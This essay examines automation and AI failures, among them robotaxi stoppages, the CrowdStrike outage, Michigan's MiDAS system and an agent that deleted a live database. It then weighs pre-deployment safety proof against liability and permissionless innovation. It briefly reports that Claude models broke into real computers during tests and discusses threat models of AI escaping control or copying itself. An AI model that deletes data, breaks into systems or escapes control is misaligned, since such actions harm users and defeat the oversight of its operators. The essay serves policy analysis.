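| Boeing 737 MAX | Software pushes the nose down repeatedly | One false sensor reading | Passengers and crew | Within days of the first crash | Grounding, after a second crash |
| Tesla Autopilot | The car doesn't avoid a hazard and the driver doesn't step in | A situation that the software mishandles | People in the Tesla and other road users | Years, for the overall pattern | Nothing clearly; the effect of the 2023 recall is uncertain |
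| Waymo in San Francisco | Cars wait in the road for remote help | A power cut | Other road users, and people who needed an ambulance or firefighters | The same day | Waymo took its cars off the streets |
| Baidu in Wuhan | About 100 cars stop in traffic | Probably a lost connection to the servers | Passengers and other drivers | At once | Staff and police dealt with the cars, and the service stopped |
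| PocketOS | An agent deletes a live database | Login details that don't match | Car rental companies and their customers | Within ten minutes | Nothing; the host recovered the data later |

### What recurs

Several backups depended on what they were supposed to back up. A steamboat's pump stopped when the boat stopped, and PocketOS lost its recent backups along with its database. The blackout overwhelmed Waymo's remote assistants and the hotline meant to back them up, though both were probably adequate on a normal day.

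People were often responsible for stopping a failure but had no realistic chance of doing so. Boeing counted on pilots to react faster than one of its own test pilots had managed. Tesla's owners had to stay alert after months of watching the car drive well. The agent at PocketOS deleted everything in nine seconds. When a person is nominally in charge, the company can also blame that person for the failure, as Tesla and Amazon did.

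The damage was much larger because the units were identical. Every MAX had the same flaw, and the robotaxis in each city shared a weakness that could stop many of them at once. Independent faults would almost never stop so many together.

Legislators mostly acted after people had died, as in 1852, 1938, 1962 and 2020. But California passed its 30-second hotline rule before the San Francisco blackout, and China had begun work on its robotaxi standard before the Wuhan stoppage. Companies also tend to fix the failure that has just happened. After Waymo found a way to send its cars information about power cuts, a fireworks crowd stranded them in July.

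These are all documented failures, so they can't show how often systems with the same weaknesses work well. Waymo's cars have most of these weaknesses and still injure far fewer people than human drivers do.

### Harm that people can't undo

The cases differ most in how much of the damage people could repair. San Francisco's streets were clear again within a day or so, and Railway eventually recovered PocketOS's data, but nobody could reverse the deaths of the 346 people on the two MAX flights.

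How fast the harm spreads and how long it goes unnoticed also matter. Two failures of conventional software were almost opposites in these respects.

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches computers for signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent an update to Windows computers around the world. The software expected 20 input fields, but the update provided 21, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024). This mismatch made the software read beyond its allotted memory, which crashed the computers.

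CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it had by then affected about 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services. Communications of the ACM reported that hospitals cancelled surgery, airlines grounded planes and some 911 call centres had outages of several hours.

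Withdrawing the update did little for computers that had already crashed. Staff had to repair them by hand and were still doing so four days later, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The biggest-ever global outage*. About 99% were back online after ten days. A robotaxi company that plans to use the phone network to reverse bad updates could have the same problem if an update stops its cars from connecting.

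CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages, starting with its own staff. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that for smaller updates addressing new threats, the company relied instead on an automatic checker, which had a bug, and on the success of four earlier updates of the same type. Four successes are weak evidence, because even if half of all such updates were faulty, four in a row would still have a 6% chance of succeeding.

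If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of those machines first and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Waiting delays protection when an update detects a new kind of attack, but an hour's delay usually does less harm than ten days of repairs. The company later promised to release these updates in stages.

Michigan's failure was much slower. From October 2013, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. The agency billed the people it accused for about five times their original benefits, including fines of 400% (Undark, *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*). It also took money from their wages and tax refunds, and some people lost their homes (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

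Michigan's final review covered 62,784 fraud findings that people hadn't appealed (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). The state reversed 85% of the findings the computer had made alone and 44% of those that had also gone to an investigator. Human involvement may therefore have halved the error rate, unless the investigators simply received stronger cases, but it still let through about 10,000 wrong accusations. The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016).

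In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to defraud anyone. The computer could detect a mismatch between two records, which is poor evidence of intent.

The agency went on using the computer to issue fraud findings for 22 months. Each victim saw only their own case, and the errors looked like success in the agency's accounts. A fund that collected penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. If the agency had reopened ten of the computer's findings at random in the first month, it could have expected to reverse eight or nine, which would have exposed the problem. Starting with a single county would not have helped unless somebody had checked the results there.

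Michigan Public (2017) reported that the state refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people. About 3,000 people waited until January 2024 for a court to approve another $20 million, which could not restore lost homes or years of good credit.

### Whether such accidents are inevitable

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see. They are also tightly coupled, which means one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack. Small faults can then combine and spread before anyone understands what is happening. Extra safety devices may not help, because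 each one makes the system more complex.

The San Francisco blackout fits this theory well. The cautious rule for dark signals, the shared team of assistants and the emergency hotline each made sense separately, but together they left cars blocking the streets and firefighters unable to get help. The MAX fits less well because it depended on one sensor, and a Boeing employee had asked about that weakness more than a year before the plane entered service, so ordinary good engineering could have prevented the crashes. Michigan's failure also fits less well, because the agency had months of slack that it didn't use.

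Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, took a more hopeful view. They studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that run dangerous systems with very few accidents. These high-reliability organisations train constantly and investigate small errors before they grow. They also let whoever is closest to a problem act on it, so even a junior sailor can halt landings on a carrier.

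Perrow thought no organisation could fully meet the demands of a system that was both complex and tightly coupled. Tight coupling requires strict central control because there is no time for discussion, while complexity requires people on the spot to improvise. The Berkeley researchers replied that carrier crews switch between the two, following the hierarchy on routine days and deferring to expertise when the pressure rises.

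Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In one of his examples, from the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota raised a sabotage alarm about an intruder that turned out to be a bear. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the warning into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and staff only just stopped them. Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow, although no accident has caused a nuclear explosion.

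AI companies would find it hard to copy how an aircraft carrier operates. Its crew practises the same operations thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, and the navy pays for plenty of extra crew. AI companies change their software often and compete on cost. They could more easily loosen the coupling, for instance by releasing updates in stages or letting a robotaxi leave traffic without waiting for advice.

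### AI in industrial control

Waterworks and power stations run on operational technology, the computers and devices that read sensors, open valves and switch circuits. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries published in December 2025, gives advice on using AI in these systems.

Machine learning is already used close to the equipment, for example to predict when a generator will need repair. Language models are mostly used in business offices, where they may analyse data from the plant. The agencies say they "almost certainly should not be used" for safety decisions. They warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators know about it. They also expect tighter coupling to increase the risk of cascading failures, which was also Perrow's concern.

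The agencies recommend sending data out of the plant to the AI system without giving the system permanent access to the plant. Operators should be able to return to older automation or manual control, and should practise checking the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor. They should also find out which of their devices contain AI, since some vendors now build it in and the device may need an internet connection to work. This advice is good, but all of it is voluntary. Coldicutt and colleagues found that growing use of general-purpose AI in infrastructure is likely to create risks that current assurance methods can't handle.

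### How a local failure could become a catastrophe

In this section, a catastrophe means thousands of deaths, or damage that takes years to repair. A local failure would probably need most of the following conditions to become one.

| Link | Condition | How far it has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wide dependence | People can't manage for long without the service | Observed with conventional software, less so with AI |
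| Lost fallback | Staff can't run the service by hand, and the backups fail | Skills do fade under automation, but their loss across a whole service is conjecture |
| Shared source | Many operators rely on one model or supplier | Observed with cloud and security software; little evidence yet for AI agents |
| Cascade | The failure spreads to other services | Observed, mostly without AI |
| Trigger | An accident, an attack or a misaligned model strikes | Accidents and attacks are common, but a catastrophe from a misaligned model is conjecture |

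Nobody has seen an AI failure in which all five came together.

Manual skills can disappear without anyone deciding to give them up. HFES's *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), a statement by a society of human factors researchers, cites decades of research in which automation weakened people's manual skills and their awareness of what a system was doing. Suppose 40 operators can run a water network by hand, 10% leave each year, and their replacements learn only the AI system. After ten years, 14 of the original operators remain, and few of them may have practised recently. Unless the utility regularly switches the AI off for a drill, it might not discover that it lacks skilled operators until the AI fails.

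Failures at shared suppliers have already caused wide outages. In October 2025 a flaw in Amazon's cloud, AWS, left one of its databases with an empty entry in the internet's address system. The automated software that managed those entries failed to repair it, AWS explained. Other Amazon services that relied on the database then had trouble, according to InfoQ (2025). AI agents could similarly fail together if they use the same underlying model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, includes this risk but notes that there is little evidence of it among deployed agents.

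The clearest recent cascade was the blackout of 28 April 2025, in which mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power in about 90 seconds (Digital Substation). An expert panel found many interacting causes, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, does not list AI among them. Voltage rose quickly and generators disconnected one after another. A generator disconnects to protect itself from damage, much as a robotaxi stops to avoid a crash. Either response is reasonable for one machine but can be disastrous when many do it together.

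The San Francisco blackout was a small cascade that did involve AI, since one of the stranded robotaxis got in the way of firefighters at the substation where the blackout began.

Attacks are a more worrying trigger than accidents. An accident is likely to happen on an ordinary day, when most backups work, but an attacker can choose a freezing night and disable the backups first. The *International AI Safety Report* found that criminals and groups linked to governments were already using AI in their operations, though it was uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

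A misaligned model is the most speculative trigger. The same experts define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The systems would need the ability to escape control, a tendency to use that ability, and a position that gave them the opportunity. Some experts think this could end in human extinction. Others expect AI will never be capable enough, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

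The experts judged that the AI systems of late 2025 weren't capable enough, but that judgement is now a year old. They also reported that the length of the tasks an agent could complete alone had been doubling about every seven months, a pace that would more than triple it in a year. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic still concluded that the risk was low, mainly because the AI's capabilities were limited. People have more direct control over the opportunity, because they choose which systems an AI can reach and what permissions it has.

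Governments aren't ready for such an emergency, according to *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025). They found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and they warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. They recommend regular exercises and ask governments to consider requiring companies to report incidents.

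AI systems are even harder to contain when people have no fallback. San Francisco's mayor could ask Waymo to take its cars off the streets because passengers had other ways to get home. Officials would hesitate to switch off an AI system that ran the water supply if nobody could run the supply by hand.

The five conditions also make one another more likely. For example, a country that depends heavily on AI is more likely to lose its manual skills and to rely on a few large suppliers. To illustrate with invented figures, if each condition has a 20% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is one in 3,125. If the first still has a 20% chance, but each later one has a 50% chance once those before it hold, the chance rises to one in 80. Keeping people able to run essential services by hand would reduce the risk from every kind of trigger.

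### Why sceptics doubt it

Infrastructure is much less uniform than a robotaxi fleet. CISA and its partners describe plants full of old equipment, custom-built systems and incompatible data formats from many suppliers. They treat this as an obstacle to adopting AI, but it also offers some protection, because one bad update can't easily reach every pump and power station. Operators also replace this equipment slowly, which gives engineers time to find problems.

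Essential services also recover. After the Iberian blackout, power was back within 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* notes that people considered this a masterstroke given the size of the outage. It also lists a lack of automation among the factors in the blackout, so keeping automation out of the grid could be dangerous too.

These are good reasons to doubt that a single AI accident will soon cause a catastrophe through the power or water supply. They are weaker for cloud computing, payments and emergency dispatch, where software is more uniform and companies can update it quickly. Hospitals, airlines and call centres have little in common, but their systems failed at the same time because they used the same CrowdStrike product.

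The recovery times also come from services whose staff still knew how to restart them. The Iberian blackout was also an accident. An attacker or a misaligned model might interfere with the repairs or try to cause another blackout, so a grid that recovers from an accident in 16 hours could take much longer.

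## The argument for safety before deployment, and the objections

Requiring proof of safety before deployment can make sense even if a catastrophe is unlikely. The argument for it has five premises:

1. A failure could do severe harm to people who never agreed to take the risk.
2. Fines, recalls and compensation can't repair some of that harm.
3. Developers know the most about the risk and gain the most from launching quickly.
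4. A system becomes harder to withdraw as people come to depend on it.
5. Developers can show safety well enough for a regulator to tell acceptable systems from dangerous ones.

The conclusion is that developers should have to show that a system is safe before they deploy it. This depends on how much harm a delay would do as well as on the five premises, because waiting could do more harm than good even if all five are true.

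### Russell's burden of proof

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who wants AI to be safe by construction, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that providers should have to show that a product meets specified safety criteria before anyone deploys or sells it (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023). He accepted that providers might be unable to do so, saying, "If that's not possible, so be it." He said that nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches are already regulated this way.

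Russell admitted that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (December 2023), he called "safe" too vague a requirement and suggested starting with "red lines". Developers would have to prove, for example, that a system won't copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. Regulators would remove any system that crossed a line. He said these rules were necessary for safety but not sufficient.

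Red lines are easier to check than a general claim of safety, but they still need interpretation. For example, Claude models broke into real computers during Anthropic's tests after the company had told them they were in a simulation. A regulator would have to decide whether those break-ins crossed a red line.

Strictly requiring proof that a system will not defame anyone would take nearly every chatbot off the market, because almost any language model can invent a false accusation about a real person. That is a severe restriction for preventing a harm that courts can often compensate. The case for requiring proof that a system will not copy itself is much stronger, because people might never find all the copies.

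### Delay has victims too

RAND's model of automated cars and the history of drug approval both suggest that waiting to deploy a technology can kill people. The people who die because of the delay didn't consent to that risk either. A pedestrian hit by a drunk driver never agreed to share the road with him, and a robotaxi in the driver's place might have stopped in time.

So a lack of consent can't settle whether to wait, but it affects who should decide. A regulator answers to the public and can weigh the people at risk from the system against those at risk without it, while a company also has to consider its profits.

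Delay does far more harm with some systems than with others. Keeping Waymo's cars off the road for a year would probably have led to more injuries. A year's delay in deploying an agent that removes duplicate customer records would mostly waste office workers' time. People who cite the victims of delay should therefore estimate how many there would be, just as people who cite a possible disaster should explain how it could happen.

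### Liability and insurance

The main alternative to prior approval is to let companies launch and make them pay for any harm. A company that expects to pay has a reason to prevent accidents, and it can choose the cheapest way to do so without waiting for official approval. This works well when the harm is modest and easy to trace, and money can compensate for it. For example, if an agent deletes a customer's bookings, a court can estimate the lost income.

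Liability works badly when the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets runs a system that has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The damage averages $100 million a year, but the company can't lose more than its $1 billion, so its own loss averages only $1 million a year. It would therefore lose money by spending $10 million a year on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would save society far more than that.

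Compulsory insurance can narrow this gap. An insurer responsible for the full $100 billion would charge at least $100 million a year, so the company would buy the safeguard to lower its premium. But insurers have no record of past AI disasters to base a price on. Carpenter (2026) points out in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and recommends the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The estimates would be rough, but they would come from people who aren't selling the AI system.

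Insurers can also run out of money, and compensation can't bring back people who have died. The United States has limited nuclear operators' liability since 1957, but it also requires them to get a licence before starting a reactor. That combination makes sense for any technology whose worst accident would bankrupt its owner.

### What developers know and what they gain

Developers have the best access to evidence about their systems, but they aren't always the first to recognise a danger. San Francisco's firefighters knew more than Waymo about what happens when a robotaxi blocks a fire engine. A regulator should therefore listen to emergency workers, customers and outside researchers, as well as the developer applying to deploy.

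Companies also have some reason to be careful, as Cruise found when it lost its permits and then its funding. But competition pushes them to hurry. Russell told NDTV, in *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, that leading AI chief executives privately said they wished they could stop. One told him that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl might be the best case, because it would make governments regulate. This is second-hand evidence from someone who campaigns for regulation. Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* that Russell has also accused executives of playing "Russian roulette" with humanity.

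The burden of proof affects how much a company reveals. Lawfare, discussing an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes that AI companies have no clear business interest in disclosing some information about their training practices, though regulators probably need it. A developer benefits from withholding evidence of danger if a regulator has to prove that a system is dangerous, but missing evidence counts against the developer if it has to prove that the system is safe. This may be the best reason to put the burden on developers, and it doesn't require assuming that they are reckless.

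A common objection is that nobody can learn enough about safety without using the technology. OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* compares AI with electricity, which became safer as people added layers of protection. The foundation is not a neutral source, but the comparison is useful. Some of Waymo's problems, such as the overloaded hotline, became obvious only during a real blackout.

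But faulty wiring usually burns down one house, and the neighbours can call the fire brigade. Learning from accidents is much less attractive when the first one could disable every unit at once. The objection therefore supports small trials much better than it supports launching a system everywhere.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British researcher David Collingridge described a problem that affects most new technologies. At first, people can easily change the technology, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

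In the first month after installing an AI controller, a water company could probably return to its old equipment within days. Ten years later, it may have neither the equipment nor anyone who can use it. If the company then discovers that the controller sometimes makes dangerous mistakes, it might have to keep using the controller.

Governments can still withdraw some AI systems quickly. In June 2026 the US government forced two Anthropic models off the market, and they were unavailable worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Customers could use other companies' models in the meantime, but a city couldn't go without water for that long.

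The dilemma is also a problem for people who want proof in advance, because they are asking for it when the least evidence exists. One response is to start with laws that require transparency, which would give governments the evidence they need to write stricter rules later. Dario Amodei argued for this approach, but Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objected that, by his own estimate, powerful AI was only a year or two away, so the stricter rules might arrive too late. Amodei has since proposed binding rules.

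Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can correct easily if they turn out badly. In infrastructure, this means keeping the old controls, making staff practise with them, and avoiding dependence on one supplier. A utility that does all this can recover if it has misjudged its AI system. Regulators can also check these precautions before launch, even when they can't predict how the AI will behave.

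### Whether any test can cover a general-purpose system

If nobody can test a general-purpose model thoroughly enough to show that it is safe, requiring proof amounts to a ban.

Russell is willing to accept that. In a 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he said companies complain that they can't make confident statements about their systems' safety and that China will win if they are required to. He replied that the companies created this problem by choosing a technology nobody understands. He imagined an aviation industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers. The birds eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean, so the Federal Aviation Administration tells the breeders to come back when they can prove the birds are safe.

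The story is persuasive about who should bear the consequences of a bad choice of technology. But regulators could reject the birds without losing much because aeroplanes existed. Russell acknowledged in the same talk that his own approach was some distance from replacing products like ChatGPT.

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI, and that outsiders can verify whether companies comply. An auditor might check who can alter a model, or whether the company investigated every failed test. These questions have definite answers, unlike the question of how a model will respond to every possible request. But a good process doesn't guarantee a safe product. Boeing and its regulator followed the established process when they certified the 737 MAX.

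For infrastructure, it is usually better to test whether an AI system does its specific job safely than to test everything the model can do. If a small verified program blocks any dangerous command to a power network, inspectors don't need to know how the model would respond to unrelated requests. Developers can therefore plausibly show that an AI system with narrow permissions is safe enough, but nobody can yet show this for a very capable model with broad access to the internet and other computers.

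### Small companies and foreign rivals

Requiring approval tends to favour large companies because they can spread the cost over more sales. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* describes research in which small technology firms suffered more from regulation, while large IT service providers showed no significant decline. But the article finds that uncertainty about regulation also discourages investment, especially by small firms. A start-up may therefore prefer a published test to a vague duty of care and the threat of a sudden ban. It would also benefit if regulators demanded much less evidence for 50 robotaxis than for 5,000.

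A country that waits might also fall behind rivals that don't. This is a serious worry for the development of frontier models, where a lead could bring military and economic power, but it is less convincing for infrastructure. If the United States tests AI controllers before installing them in its waterworks, foreign suppliers have to pass the same tests to sell there. American utilities might save money more slowly than Chinese ones, but they wouldn't lose customers to them. China also showed that it is willing to wait when it stopped issuing robotaxi permits for about three months after the Wuhan stoppage.

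To deal with developers who ignore the rules, Russell proposes building computer chips that run only software with a proof of safety. Such chips could make a ban on unsafe systems easier to enforce, but nobody can yet write the necessary proof for a large language model.

### The case for permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, is one of the best-known opponents of prior approval. He supports "permissionless innovation", the idea that society does best when people can create new things without asking first. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he calls the precautionary alternative the "mother, may I" approach.

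Thierer accepts some regulation. His *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) describes a range of approaches from a red light (precaution) to a green light (permission), with many hybrids in between, and asks which end the law should start closer to. R Street Institute's *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* argues for green, on the grounds that precaution treats inventions as guilty until proven innocent and that a permissive approach helped make American technology companies so successful. It accepts that AI will need some safeguards but says they should be flexible. The institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises Thierer's rule that experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses.

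He also worries about how governments would use the power to approve AI. After the administration acted against Anthropic in June 2026, he warned about the treatment of "politically unfavored actors", according to *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). In September, Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked a bill to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) says the bill envisioned comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article that cites Thierer, argues more generally that the urge to legislate is often stronger than the justification for it.

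Thierer is right about most software. A new photo-editing app can't cause a blackout, and if an approval office discouraged people from making useful apps, nobody would notice the loss. But the comparison with criminal trials doesn't work well. Courts presume innocence because jailing an innocent person is usually a worse mistake than freeing a guilty one. With new products, which mistake is worse depends on the product. Delaying a good photo app is worse than releasing a mediocre one, but a dangerous grid controller could do far more harm than a delay in releasing a good one.

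Thierer's exception for concrete, near-term threats is reasonable, though it can easily miss a new kind of failure. In 1937, for example, Elixir Sulfanilamide looked like a more convenient version of an established drug. But the exception might also cover more infrastructure than he would like. Stopped robotaxis have already delayed an ambulance, so a government could follow his rule and still require a company to show that its cars can get out of the way.

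### Resilience as the main defence

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations change. They disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and with people who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake, and cite resistance to self-driving cars as an example.

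They also want to improve the processes that slow new technology down. If clinical trials delay cures, for instance, researchers should ask how to make the trials faster. The same approach could improve AI approval. A regulator with enough expert staff can shorten delays without lowering its standards, as the FDA did when it hired more drug reviewers in the 1990s.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, compared AI with electricity and the internet. A later essay by Kapoor and colleagues, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argues against restricting the release of models. Rivals can match the leading models within months, so restrictions would gain little time, and governments would need more and more power to maintain them. The essay compares such restrictions with American attempts to restrict encryption software, which courts and officials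 eventually reversed. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Kapoor and colleagues consider resilience, the ability to withstand harm and adapt to it, the most neglected defence against AI risks.

Instead, Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to help hospitals, power grids and schools find weaknesses in their computer systems, and to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help no matter which model an attacker uses. They concede that restricting access might help in the short run, and that the US government has been bad at building resilience.

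Their case against requiring approval is weaker for AI in infrastructure. They call an intervention "extraordinary" if it restricts activity before any harm has happened, burdens companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. An intervention that does more of these things needs a stronger justification. A law requiring approval for AI grid controllers would do only the first, because a company that deployed a faulty controller would be directly responsible for any blackout it caused.

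*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats adaptation as a complement to limits on AI's capabilities. That seems right for infrastructure too. Regulators sometimes approve unsafe systems, and a country that can run its grid by hand is safer when they do. But resilience takes years to build, so a government that relies on it should check that it exists before handing control to the AI system.

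### Deploy now, wait or start small

An invented example shows when each policy makes sense. An AI system could run a country's power grid and prevent blackouts that kill 100 people a year. But it may have a hidden flaw that would cause a much worse national blackout in its first year and kill 10,000 people, after which the government would scrap it. Officials are planning for the next ten years and have three choices:

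- **Deploy now.** The system runs the whole grid immediately.
- **Wait.** Engineers test it in simulation for two years. If it has the flaw, they have a 50% chance of finding it. If they find nothing, the system runs the whole grid.
- **Start small.** The system runs an isolated 1% of the grid for a year. If it has the flaw, there is a 90% chance that the flaw causes a local blackout during the trial, killing 100 people. If nothing goes wrong, the system then runs the whole grid.

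The table gives the average number of lives that each choice saves over the ten years, after subtracting any deaths it causes.

| Chance of a flaw | Deploy now | Wait | Start small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 945 | 771 | 891 |
| 2% | 780 | 684 | 861 |
| 5% | 450 | 510 | 801 |

If *p* is the chance of a flaw, the averages are:

- Deploy now: 1,000 − 11,000*p*
- Wait: 800 − 5,800*p*
- Start small: 901 − 1,991*p*

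Deploying now is best if the chance of a flaw is below about 1.1%. Above that, it is better to start small. Waiting becomes better than deploying now at about 3.8%, but it never beats starting small. (If the chance is above about 45%, the government should reject the system.)

If the system has a 2% chance of a flaw, starting small loses 97 lives on average because most of the country waits a year for a system that is probably sound. But it also prevents 178 deaths on average because the trial usually exposes the flaw before it can affect everyone. The net gain of 81 lives is the value of being able to reject the system after learning more about it.

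Economists call this option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that it can justify postponing an irreversible decision, even if going ahead looks slightly better on average. Option value depends on learning something useful during the delay. If the two years of simulation never revealed a flaw, waiting would have no benefit, and it would lead to 200 deaths if the system was sound. Deaths caused by delay are also irreversible, and this example counts them the same as deaths caused by deployment.

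Starting small also works only if the trial can't cause the full disaster. If the trial area is connected to the rest of the grid, the flaw could still black out the whole country. The trial would then offer no protection, and deploying everywhere at once would be better than starting small. The government should deploy now if the chance of a flaw is below about 3.8%, and wait for the simulations if it is higher. If the chance is above about 14%, it shouldn't deploy the system even if the simulations find nothing, unless engineers can develop a better test.

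In reality, nobody would know the chance of a flaw. Experts might put it anywhere from 0.1% to 5%. Compared with deploying now, an isolated trial would lead to about 90 more deaths on average if the chance is 0.1%, but about 350 fewer if it is 5%. Unless the company can show that the chance is very low, the trial is the better choice.

### A graded precondition

A single standard for every AI system would be too strict for office software or too weak for a power grid. A better rule would demand more proof when a failure could be more severe, harder to reverse or larger in scale. It might look like this:

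| Deployment | Worst plausible failure | What the company must show first |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that sorts one company's records | Lost work, which backups can restore | Nothing beyond ordinary legal duties |
| 50 robotaxis in one district | A few deaths | An independent assessor has checked the safety case, and staff can quickly clear stopped cars |
| 5,000 robotaxis across a city | Many deaths from one bad update, or blocked ambulances in a disaster | Good results from a smaller fleet, plus a test in which all the cars lose contact at once |
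| AI control of a water or power network | Thousands of deaths | Independent approval, verified limits on the AI's commands, and drills in which staff run the network by hand |
| A system that could escape its operator's control | Permanent harm, even from one copy | The risk is below a strict limit before any trial outside a secure laboratory |

The regulator should decide which row applies, because companies have an incentive to choose an easier one. Boeing gave MCAS a low hazard rating, which let the company avoid more demanding safety work. The regulator also has to consider how many systems share a weakness. If 10,000 companies use the same agent, and one update could make it delete all their records, the agent no longer belongs in the first row.

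The required proof could rise roughly in line with the number of people at risk. Suppose a country tolerates an average of one death per century from a particular system. It could then accept a failure that kills ten people once in 1,000 years, but one that kills 10,000 only once in a million years. No trial could last long enough to show that a failure is that rare, so the company would need a design with independent safeguards and a convincing argument that one fault couldn't disable them all.

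Russell has suggested numerical limits for the most extreme risks, according to The New World's *Germansplaining*. He said that people accept a one in a million chance per year of a nuclear meltdown, and might accept a one in 100 million chance that AI causes human extinction. He added that some AI chief executives acknowledge a risk closer to one in ten. These estimates may cover different periods, but even if the one in ten is spread over 50 years and the limit applies to each year, the risk is about 200,000 times the limit. Nobody can measure the chance of extinction precisely, but even if the executives' estimate were 1,000 times too high, the risk would still be about 200 times the limit.

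The graded rule addresses some objections better than others. It leaves most software to Thierer's permissive approach and to liability law. It lets companies learn from real use, provided they start where mistakes do little harm. It also tests for resilience by requiring a utility to show that people can manage without the AI.

Delay would still harm people, especially if a regulator took years to approve a system that saves lives. Large companies would still handle the paperwork more easily than small ones. Officials could still abuse their power, although published standards and a right of appeal would help limit this. Foreign developers might also take the lead in the most powerful models while domestic developers waited for permission.

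The objection that no test can cover a general-purpose system still applies almost in full to the last row of the table. The rule would prohibit deploying such a system until researchers find a way to show that it will stay under control. Russell accepts that consequence, while Thierer would see it as the kind of ban he has opposed for years.
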